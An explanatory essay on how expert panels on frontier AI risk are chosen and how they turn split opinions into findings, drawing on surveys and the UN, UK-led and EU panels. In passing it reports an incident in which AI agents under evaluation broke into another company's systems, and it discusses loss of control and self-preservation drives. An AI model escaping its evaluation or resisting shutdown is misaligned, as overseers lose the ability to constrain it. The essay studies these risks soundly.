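# Consensus and Dissent in Expert Panels on Frontier AI Risk

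## What expert panels on frontier AI risk are asked to do

The United Nations General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. It described its preliminary report, published that July, as a "broad consensus" and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point contained in this document" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

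The field they assess is also unsettled. At the launch, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that some researchers believe AI progress has reached a plateau, while others expect capabilities to keep growing exponentially. He said he saw no evidence of a plateau, but added that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in two years, or even in six months, according to the UN transcript of the briefing. The transcript's wording is approximate because speech-recognition software produced it.

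An expert panel here means a named group of specialists appointed to assess a question jointly. Governments have set up several such panels on frontier AI risk since 2023. Researchers who publish separately can contradict one another for decades, but a panel has to report by a deadline, usually in a single document.

### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, programming or analysing images, while a narrow system does one. Newer systems keep replacing the most capable ones, so assessments of frontier AI age quickly. The UN panel's figures ran to May 2026, and by 1 July its other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, was saying that May felt like a while ago.

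The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes using AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks are harms to society and the economy from wide adoption, such as lost jobs or people becoming less able to decide for themselves.

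Loss of control, which experts disagree about, means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The UN panel used almost the same definition in its first thematic brief, which it announced in September 2026 in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Read literally, the definition covers both an agent that slips out of a test for a few days and a future system that nobody can ever switch off, so two experts can accept it and still worry about very different events. The panel itself distinguished what the incident had shown from what might follow in more capable agents.

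Governments turn to panels for these questions because of what the UN panel and the Safety Report both call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change faster than researchers can gather evidence about their effects. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but if it waits for conclusive data, the harm may already have happened. Until those data exist, governments have to rely on the judgment of specialists. Specialists can differ so much because two competent people may draw opposite conclusions from the same thin evidence, and no experiment is yet available to test either conclusion.

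### Unanimity, consensus, majority and dissent

Suppose the 40 members of the UN panel consider a draft statement that no known method guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. The panel is unanimous if all 40 actively support the statement. It has consensus if no member objects strongly enough to block it. Six members might think the statement too strong, whether or not they say so, and still let it pass. A majority is a weaker standard still, since it needs only 21 members' support, even if the other 19 object.

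Dissent is a member's stated disagreement with the panel's conclusion, reasoning or wording. A minority opinion is a view that fewer than half of the members hold, whether or not anyone publishes it. If the six doubters keep quiet, the panel contains a minority opinion but no dissent, and outsiders cannot tell from the finished text that the panel was not unanimous.

People who write about panels and people who sit on them often blur these terms. Ressa told reporters in July that the UN report was "the minimum we all agree on", which amounts to claiming unanimity on every sentence in it. In the printed report, the panel's members affirm only a "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably they meant "unanimous"), which is consensus in the sense given above. The printed wording is the safer guide because the panel took responsibility for it as a body, while Ressa was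 speaking off the cuff from an airport. Diplomats use "consensus" in another way. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the panel "by consensus", which in UN practice means that no state asked for a vote.

### Three standing panels

The oldest of the three main panels advises on a report that other people write. The British government announced this international report on the safety of advanced AI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice records that it commissioned Bengio to chair the report. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. In July 2025 the UK government listed 33 seats: one for each of the 30 countries it had invited to the summit, and one each for the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development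 (OECD). Two seats were vacant. The United States held a seat on that list, but it is not among the 32 nominating countries and organisations that Bengio and colleagues name in the February 2026 edition.

The members of this panel comment on a consolidated draft, and the UK government also expects them to promote the findings at home. A writing team of more than 30 people has full discretion over the text, and Bengio, as Chair, has final responsibility for it. The series so far consists of an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Under its standing disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments behind it. The experts from thirty countries had the chance to object, and the writers incorporated their comments "where appropriate", so citing the Safety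 Report as something those experts agreed on claims more than the process delivers.

The UN panel writes its own report. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, and the panel's *FAQ* outlines its work. Its 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel must give the General Assembly an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any, and it may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It has no power to set or enforce rules. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published the preliminary report on 1 July. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is to inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

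These two panels' remits overlap less than their titles suggest. The UN panel covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, but the resolution confines it to non-military matters. The Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's work.

The third body is a scientific panel of independent experts, provided for in the European Union's AI Act. It helps the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by warning it of systemic risks. An implementing regulation of March 2025 sets out how the panel works. Under the European Union's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), members adopt their own rules by simple majority, in agreement with a secretariat, and must publish them. They can also ask the Commission to request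 information from a company that provides a general-purpose model. The panel therefore advises and warns an authority that can act against named firms, rather than producing a yearly survey of the evidence. A disagreement among its members could directly affect whether an investigation begins, whereas a disagreement in the UN panel affects the wording of a report.

### Panels that collect estimates

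All three bodies eventually have to agree on wording, if only for a warning, but an elicitation panel does not. Elicitation means asking experts for judgments, often probabilities, by a fixed method. The organiser asks each person the same precisely worded question, records each answer, and either reports the spread or combines the answers by a formula, which is called aggregation.

A panel can produce a result without its members agreeing. For example, five experts might estimate the probability of some event by 2030 as 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The median (the middle answer) is 5 per cent and the mean is 17.6 per cent. The organiser can report either as the panel's result, even though no expert has changed their estimate or negotiated with the others. The two figures differ by more than a factor of three, and the members haven't voted on which to use. A careful organiser prints all five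 estimates, so that readers can see that most of the group thinks the event unlikely while one member thinks it more likely than not.

A panel that produces text has no comparable way to show how widely its members disagree. If the same five people had to draft a statement together, they would probably write that the event "cannot be ruled out", which all five could sign. A set of probabilities, however, doesn't explain how the event would come about or which safeguard might prevent it, and it covers only the question the organiser thought to ask.

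The two methods can inform each other. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report drew on new work by the OECD and by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and practised forecasters, to give policymakers more specific scenarios. The report then presents the spread of expert opinion as evidence, and no contributor has to dissent from the report openly.

### What governments can do with the result

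These reports are written mainly for governments, which Ressa called the UN panel's primary audience. The panel wrote that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. In those countries, ministries can use the report in place of expert staff. The report also goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Like the panel, the forum has no regulatory power.

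Neither the UN panel nor the Safety Report recommends policies. Bengio defended this restriction at the launch, arguing that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the facts. The restriction narrows what members have to agree on, because two people who want opposite laws can still endorse the same description of the evidence. Members remain free to advocate policies elsewhere. On 13 October 2026, Bengio was among some 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee the containment of advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

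An agreed finding is useful mostly because it gives negotiators one less thing to dispute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told the UN's AI panel at its first meeting that its work would help decision-makers "move from competing claims to shared facts". Its members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. If none of them blocked a finding, a delegation from one of those countries cannot easily reject it by citing a compatriot's objection. Ministers can then accept the finding and negotiate over what to do about it. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper includes a similar argument from climate change, where experience suggests that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. But Tony Oweke, who once represented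 a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that bodies of this kind lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility.

Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", arguing that forty scientists who have to agree move towards the centre rather than the most alarming claim. That is a plausible account of how such a text is produced, but it supports only half of her conclusion, because bargaining towards the centre removes the most reassuring claims as well as the most alarming ones. The report contains what members could all accept, and a government cannot tell from the text alone how far the more worried or less worried members would have gone.

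A split finding supplies that missing part. If 30 members of a panel consider some catastrophe extremely unlikely and ten others put its probability at one in ten, the panel might agree to write that the risk "remains uncertain". If it reports the split instead, a government can ask what the ten have seen that the other 30 have not, and whether a precaution is worth taking in case the ten are right. Reporting the split also helps decision-makers follow the advice Bengio gave at the launch, to choose policies that hold up under several possible futures. They can only do so if someone describes those futures. The reasons for a split are useful as well. Bengio said that economists disagree about AI and jobs typically because they expect AI capabilities to develop differently. A finance ministry that knows this will watch capabilities as closely as employment figures.

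The drawback of a split report is that any government can cite only the experts whose views suit it, and a costly measure is harder to defend in parliament when a quarter of the panel thought it pointless.

Critics of the UN panel think it has leaned too far towards agreement. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus. They object that it published a text that smooths over disagreement without explaining what counts as consensus or how it treats minority positions. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.) They want the panel to print competing scientific views side by side wherever no consensus exists. They are right about the missing explanation, since the preliminary report describes the panel's meetings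 but gives no rule for settling a disagreement. It is harder to tell how much disagreement was smoothed over. The panel does list subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effect of AI on economic growth, where it notes that forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions. But that is disagreement among researchers at large, and the panel does not say which of its forty members take which side.

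## Who is appointed and how far apart they start

Whether a panel contains both sides of an argument depends first on who picked its members. None of the three bodies has a published criterion for candidates' views on AI risk. Those who appoint members consider expertise, nationality, gender and independence, and the members bring whatever opinions they already hold. This matters because specialists disagree so widely in surveys that another 40 people with equally good CVs could easily start with different views.

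### Three routes to a seat

Governments and international organisations each fill one of the 33 seats on the Safety Report's advisory panel. The UK government published the list of nominees in July 2025 with no requirements for expertise, region or gender, so each ministry could decide for itself what an expert is. Going by the job titles, at least 17 of the 31 people listed worked for or advised a government, public authority or international organisation. Only four appear as academics, from Brazil, Chile, China and India. Japan named Sony's chief technology officer, and the United States named a lawyer, a deputy general counsel at its Department of Commerce.

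These nominees have less influence than their number suggests, because they gave only technical feedback on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The British government's choice of Bengio as Chair therefore mattered more than any other appointment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists him with Geoffrey Hinton among the prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. That doesn't prove that the report leans his way, and it would be hard to find a qualified chair with no view. But the views of the Chair and the writers are a better guide to the report's starting position than the views of the nominees in the 33 seats.

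The UN's procedure was longer. An open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN judged candidates on their expertise in AI and related fields. It also wanted a mix of disciplines, a balance of regions and of women and men, and people from both developing and developed countries, and it gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No nationality could have more than two members. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people for the 40 seats, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reported. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. Since the list had only as many names as seats, the selection was in effect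 made before the Assembly voted.

The European Commission selects the experts on the EU's panel and will also receive the panel's warnings. Article 68 of the AI Act gives it the power of selection, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which governs the panel's work, leaves that power with the Commission. Candidates need up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission has to ensure fair representation by gender and geography, and it decides the number of experts after consulting the board of member state representatives.

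The first two bodies share Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as well as Bengio. Gill held the UN's seat on the Safety Report's advisory panel in the 2025 list, and he coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, which supports the scientists but does not direct their work. Because of this overlap, a finding that appears in both reports has somewhat less support than two independent confirmations would give it.

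### How far apart the field stands

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

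In answer to one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in all, 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. A panel of 40 drawn at random from these researchers would have roughly 20 members with estimates below 10 per cent, ten from 10 up to 25 per cent, and ten at 25 per cent or higher.

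They were just as divided over what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower pace. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

The extinction question covers a future in which people survive but are disempowered as well as one in which they die, so a respondent who answers 20 per cent may think extinction itself is less likely than that. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the same question in the 2023 round. In another survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry, according to Portfolio. Both findings can be true, because someone can put a 10 per cent chance on a catastrophe and still worry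 more about deepfakes. A panel's report would open very differently depending on which survey the panel started from.

People who fear AI might also be more likely to respond. Grace addresses this concern in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, which covers the 2023 round, when the median was 5 per cent. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the organisers paid respondents, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the figure, but the 85 per cent who never replied may still differ in some way that nobody measured.

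The survey over-represents people who publish. It probably includes too few staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers also predate the developments of 2025 and 2026.

### Why they disagree

Severin Field's survey is much smaller, but he designed it to find out why such gaps exist. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported how well they knew certain technical terms.

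The answers fall into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that someone can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

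| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups hardly differ on whether the drives will emerge, but they differ a great deal on whether people could still turn the AI off, so a panel would probably find it much easier to write a paragraph about the first question than the second. But these averages rest on very few people. Every figure Field gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these items, and most of that group came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

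Field suspects that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from considered disagreement. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. But the correlation is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read up on it. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, but opinions barely changed. The texts took only a few minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause, one might have expected a bigger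 shift.

In the sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements. Someone drafting a report could make the same group look united by citing only the first result, or almost evenly split by citing only the second.

People also disagree because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys leading AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel deliberately favours people who are already well known. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results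 of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The forecasters in this wave estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

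| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two panel members could agree about how dangerous very capable systems would be and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of five, because one expects such systems soon and the other does not. In their written reasons, the forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before the toll got that high.

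The 10 per cent in the last row is hardly comparable with the 10 per cent median in AI Impacts' survey. LEAP's question counts deaths by a set date and assumes rapid progress, whereas AI Impacts' general question includes a permanent loss of power and has no death count, deadline or assumption of rapid progress.

The forecasters gave much higher probabilities for less severe harm. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting) said 70 per cent, and the median member of the public said 35 per cent. A panel of experts therefore starts with a much higher estimate of this risk than the public it will be writing for.

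The Institute's summary gives only medians for these risk questions, not the spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 LEAP question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The top quarter of experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and the bottom quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. There is no reason to expect a narrower spread on catastrophe, where forecasters have far less evidence.

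### The chance that a view gets a seat

Suppose a share p of the field holds some view and an appointer draws n panel members at random. Each member has a 1 − p chance of not holding the view, so the chance that none of them holds it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of the field with the view | Panel of 8 | Panel of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 33% |
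| 10% | 57% | 98.5% |
| 26% | 91% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row shows the share of AI Impacts' respondents who gave the worst outcomes a probability of 25 per cent or more. A random panel of 40 would almost always include at least one of them. A random group of eight has a 43 per cent chance of including nobody with a view that one researcher in ten holds, and a 19 per cent chance of including at least two people who hold it. The UN panel has 40 members but may set up working groups, so a view held by someone on the panel can still be absent from the small group that drafts the relevant paragraph.

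Appointers do not choose panel members at random. If people who hold a view shared by 10 per cent of experts are one-fifth as likely to be chosen as everyone else, the chance that a panel of 40 includes at least one of them falls from 98.5 to about 58 per cent. The formula also treats each seat as a separate draw, but members' opinions are correlated when one office composes the whole list or experts recommend people they trained with. If the 40 seats amounted to only ten independent choices, the chance would be 65 per cent even without any bias against the view.

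None of the three panels has published its members' own estimates, so the direction of each panel's tilt can only be inferred. A ministry that can send only one person to an international panel has good reason to choose someone dependable. That probably leaves fewer members who expect catastrophe and fewer who think the whole subject is a distraction.

The UN's open call attracted people willing to spend part of three years on a global assessment of AI, and researchers who dismiss the subject may not have applied. Balancing the panel by gender and region may also shift its opinions, though nobody intends it to. Grace reports that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people whose first degree was from Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were about a tenth of the researchers she contacted, but they hold 19 of the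 UN panel's 40 seats. If the survey averages held for the panel, its gender balance alone would make its expectations slightly more moderate than the research field's. They may well not hold, because the UN chose its members individually and from several disciplines.

The EU's independence rule excludes employees of the companies that build the models, who know those models best. It is unclear whether this makes the panel more or less optimistic. Employees have a commercial interest in reassuring people, but the non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and some of them are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent and Neel Nanda at no less than 10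 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews show that such views exist inside the companies but not how common they are.

### Choosing members for their views

An appointer who worries about these tilts could pick some members partly for their views. The case for this is strong on a small panel. Reserving one of eight seats for a view that 10 per cent of the field holds removes the 43 per cent risk of missing it, and gives it 12.5 per cent of the panel, only slightly more than its share. Field's clusters also make this practical. Opinions about goals, off switches and overstated risk tend to go together, so a few people from each cluster would represent much of the dispute. A sceptical minister will also find it harder to dismiss a warning that sceptical experts have signed.

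The objection is that a seat on a panel gives a view credibility, which some views don't deserve. If 1 per cent of the field holds a view, one seat in eight gives it more than twelve times its share. Readers who see two sides on a panel also tend to assume that the question is open. This objection seems right where evidence has settled the question. For example, a panel on AI and programming does not need a member who denies that AI systems can write working code.

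This argument is much weaker for loss of control, where both camps are large and no experiment has yet shown either to be wrong. In Field's survey, 43 per cent of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated, while a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes at 25 per cent or more. Field also cites two computer scientists with extreme views, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A panel made up of one person from each extreme would be balanced but would leave out nearly everyone in between.

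Selecting members by camp requires somebody to decide which camp each candidate belongs to, and a member chosen as the sceptic has a reason to remain one after the evidence changes. It seems better to guarantee a voice to any view that has substantial support and an argument other specialists can test, but to stop well short of equal numbers. Even then the panel is no longer a sample of the field. If an appointer seats 20 worried experts and 20 unworried ones and they later divide 20 to 20, the split reflects how the seats were filled, and a minister will need a survey to find out how many researchers hold each view.

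## The rules that turn opinions into a conclusion

An expert panel needs a decision rule, a procedure for turning its members' opinions into a conclusion. Depending on the rule, the same opinions can lead the panel to publish a firm warning, a vague one or nothing at all.

Suppose a panel of 40 considers the sentence "Developers have no reliable way to keep highly autonomous AI agents under human control." Thirty members accept it. Eight think the evidence is too weak to support it but wouldn't call it false. Two reject it because they believe ordinary security engineering is enough. These views stay fixed, so any difference in the published text comes from the rule for reaching a conclusion.

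### A chair with the last word

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the Safety Report. The Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus, and the panel should meet at least twice while each report is being written. If the meetings don't resolve a dispute, the Chair decides the substantive issue. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can ask for a note recording their differing view. The Chair also has the final say on wording, scope and who joins the writing group.

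With the example split, the Chair could keep the sentence, weaken it or cut it under the procedure. Neither the thirty who accept the sentence nor the ten who don't can outvote him. Their comments can influence him only through the strength of their reasons and the awkwardness of a printed note. One of the principles does limit him, which is that reports should state where experts agree and explain where and why the wider expert community disagrees. A chair who printed the bare sentence while many researchers outside the panel thought the evidence thin would be ignoring that principle. But he could satisfy it by describing the debate in the field, without telling readers that his own advisers had split 30 to 8 to 2.

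This dispute procedure formally covered only the first report, in its interim and full versions, and the principles called for a review before any later report. The UK government's page about the report, updated after the January 2025 edition, still describes a panel that advises the Chair under a set of principles and procedures. The 2026 edition leaves final responsibility with Bengio. So the Chair has kept his authority, but it is less clear that every step for handling disputes remains in place.

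A rule like this suits a report with a fixed deadline, and it makes clear who is responsible for flaws in the text. It also means that counting the advisers' opinions doesn't reliably predict what the report will contain.

### The UN panel's missing threshold

The resolution that created the UN panel contains no process for settling the panel's rules of procedure. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of expediency. In his reading, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must now write the rules. In March, Guterres told the whole panel that its members would establish their working methods within a few months. The panel does not appear to have published any rules since, but it has issued its first thematic brief, so someone must have decided when the brief was ready.

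The best account of what the members do in practice is the co-chairs' June report to the General Assembly, recorded in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked seven thematic working groups and chose where to contribute. A volunteer facilitator kept each group on schedule but had no additional say. The whole panel met weekly to discuss problems. After a meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from every working group formed a smaller editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text. Any member could read any group's drafts and attend any meeting.

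Ressa told the Assembly that consensus across national lines had been remarkably easy on "the overwhelming majority of issues", and that the most contested findings took the most evidence and negotiation. She didn't explain what happened to a finding when negotiation failed.

With forty members spread over seven groups, each group has about six, so a drafting group can easily lack a view that someone on the panel holds. If six members drawn at random wrote the example sentence, there would be a 15 per cent chance that all six accepted it, and a 72 per cent chance that neither of the two who reject it was among them. The real groups were not random, because members chose their own groups, and members outside a group could object at the open meetings. But Bengio said that most members already had two or three panel meetings a week, so they probably didn't sit in on many more. It is also harder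 to challenge a finished paragraph in front of forty people than to argue over a draft with five.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worded one finding in two ways in its preliminary report. It wrote in the executive summary that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in the section on governance that such methods "remain underdeveloped". Someone who thinks a few good methods exist in an early form could sign the second version but not the first. The difference may have come from negotiation, or from different people drafting the two passages. Without a rule on which wording prevails, a government can quote either as the panel's view.

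Tucker and colleagues complained that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI never defined consensus, and that complaint is still valid. They also wondered whether governments could filter the panel's text, but the panel states in its FAQ that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

### Majorities and silence in the EU panel

The law sets more of the EU panel's procedure. Under the European Union's implementing regulation, the panel needs a simple majority "of its members" to adopt its rules of procedure. On a panel of 40, that would take 21 votes regardless of attendance, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The secretariat proposes the rules, and even a unanimous panel cannot adopt a procedure that the secretariat opposes. The panel and the secretariat must review the rules at least every two years.

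The rules have to cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which somebody circulates a text with a deadline and the text passes unless a member objects in time. This saves a great deal of effort on routine matters. But when a finding is contested, it makes dissent harder. In a vote, the eight members who think the evidence is too thin can withhold their support. Under a silence procedure, each of them has to write to object, and some will decide that a sentence they consider premature, but not false, isn't worth the trouble. If all eight stay silent and the two who reject the finding are busy that week, a finding with 30 supporters passes without objection.

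The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office. Article 90 of the AI Act allows one when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Article 90 itself sets no majority for an alert. If a simple majority sufficed, the 30 supporters in the example would have nine more votes than they needed to send one.

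But members voting on an alert would be answering a different question, with a different standard of proof. A member who finds the evidence too thin for a scientific finding might still think it gives reason to suspect a risk, so most of the eight doubters could join the thirty. If all eight did, the vote of 38 to 2 would show that 38 experts wanted the Commission to look into a model, not that 38 believed the model was dangerous. Some members might also move the other way, because an alert names a company and may start an investigation. A person who would sign a general sentence about AI agents may want better evidence before doing that.

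So far, the panel's reported contribution to enforcement has been less formal. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, reports that the members appointed in June 2026 have contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. It does not mention a qualified alert. Questions are easier to combine than findings, because a question that interests only two members can still go on the list with everyone else's.

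### Two-thirds votes and government approval

Researchers connected with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed decision rules for the UN panel before the General Assembly settled its form (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report by consensus and approve reports from working groups by a two-thirds vote. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would then approve the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

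The experts' text would be the default. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but each amendment to the text would need a two-thirds vote. Morse and her co-authors argued that getting every government to agree would take too long for a yearly report on a fast-moving subject, and that the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by a two-thirds vote.

If the 40 members of the example were states on this council, the sentence would stay in the report. Thirty is more than the 27 votes needed to approve the report, and the other ten states are far short of the 27 needed to amend it. However, 14 states are enough to withhold approval from the whole report, so a bloc of 14 without the votes to amend a sentence could threaten to block the report over that sentence. The right to add a footnote makes that threat less likely, because it gives an unhappy government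 a much easier way to object.

The proposal also calls for the experts to include every credible position on an issue. This makes consensus easier to reach, because the eight doubters can accept a paragraph that gives their reasons next to the majority's, even if they would never accept the majority's sentence alone. The experts then argue about which positions are credible, and the other 38 may not consider the position of the two members who reject the finding credible.

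The General Assembly appointed 40 experts instead and gave them no council of governments. The best-known model for involving governments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its scientists write long reports, each with a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments approve the summary line by line in a plenary session, where delegates propose and debate changes and the scientists who wrote the draft say whether each change is still consistent with the full report. A sentence is approved once no government still objects to it. The full reports do not go through this process.

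Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) count 195 participating governments in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*. They credit the procedure with securing political support from all of them, but warn that it is slow, brings political negotiation into a scientific summary, and may affect what the summary emphasises or softens. Under this rule, the sentence would still need the governments' agreement after the scientists' 30–8–2 split. Even if all forty scientists backed it, one delegation could hold it up until it was weakened. The check against the chapters limits what governments can change. A government can get a sentence weakened or removed, but would struggle to get one printed that contradicts the evidence in the report.

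Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political, and that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. An AI report published in 2026 after such a cycle would have begun in 2019 or 2020, well before ChatGPT. The UN's AI panel took under four months from its first meeting to its preliminary report. In return, it gave up government approval of the text, which would have made the report harder for governments to disown later.

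### The same split under five rules

The table compares what happens to the example sentence when 30 members accept it, eight find the evidence too thin and two reject it.

| Decision rule | Does the sentence pass? | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (21 votes) | Yes, with nine votes to spare | The sentence as drafted |
| Two-thirds (27 votes) | Yes, with three votes to spare | The sentence as drafted |
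| Consensus by softened wording | Only in a weaker form | "Some evidence suggests that developers may lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI agents" |
| Strict unanimity | No | No finding on the subject |
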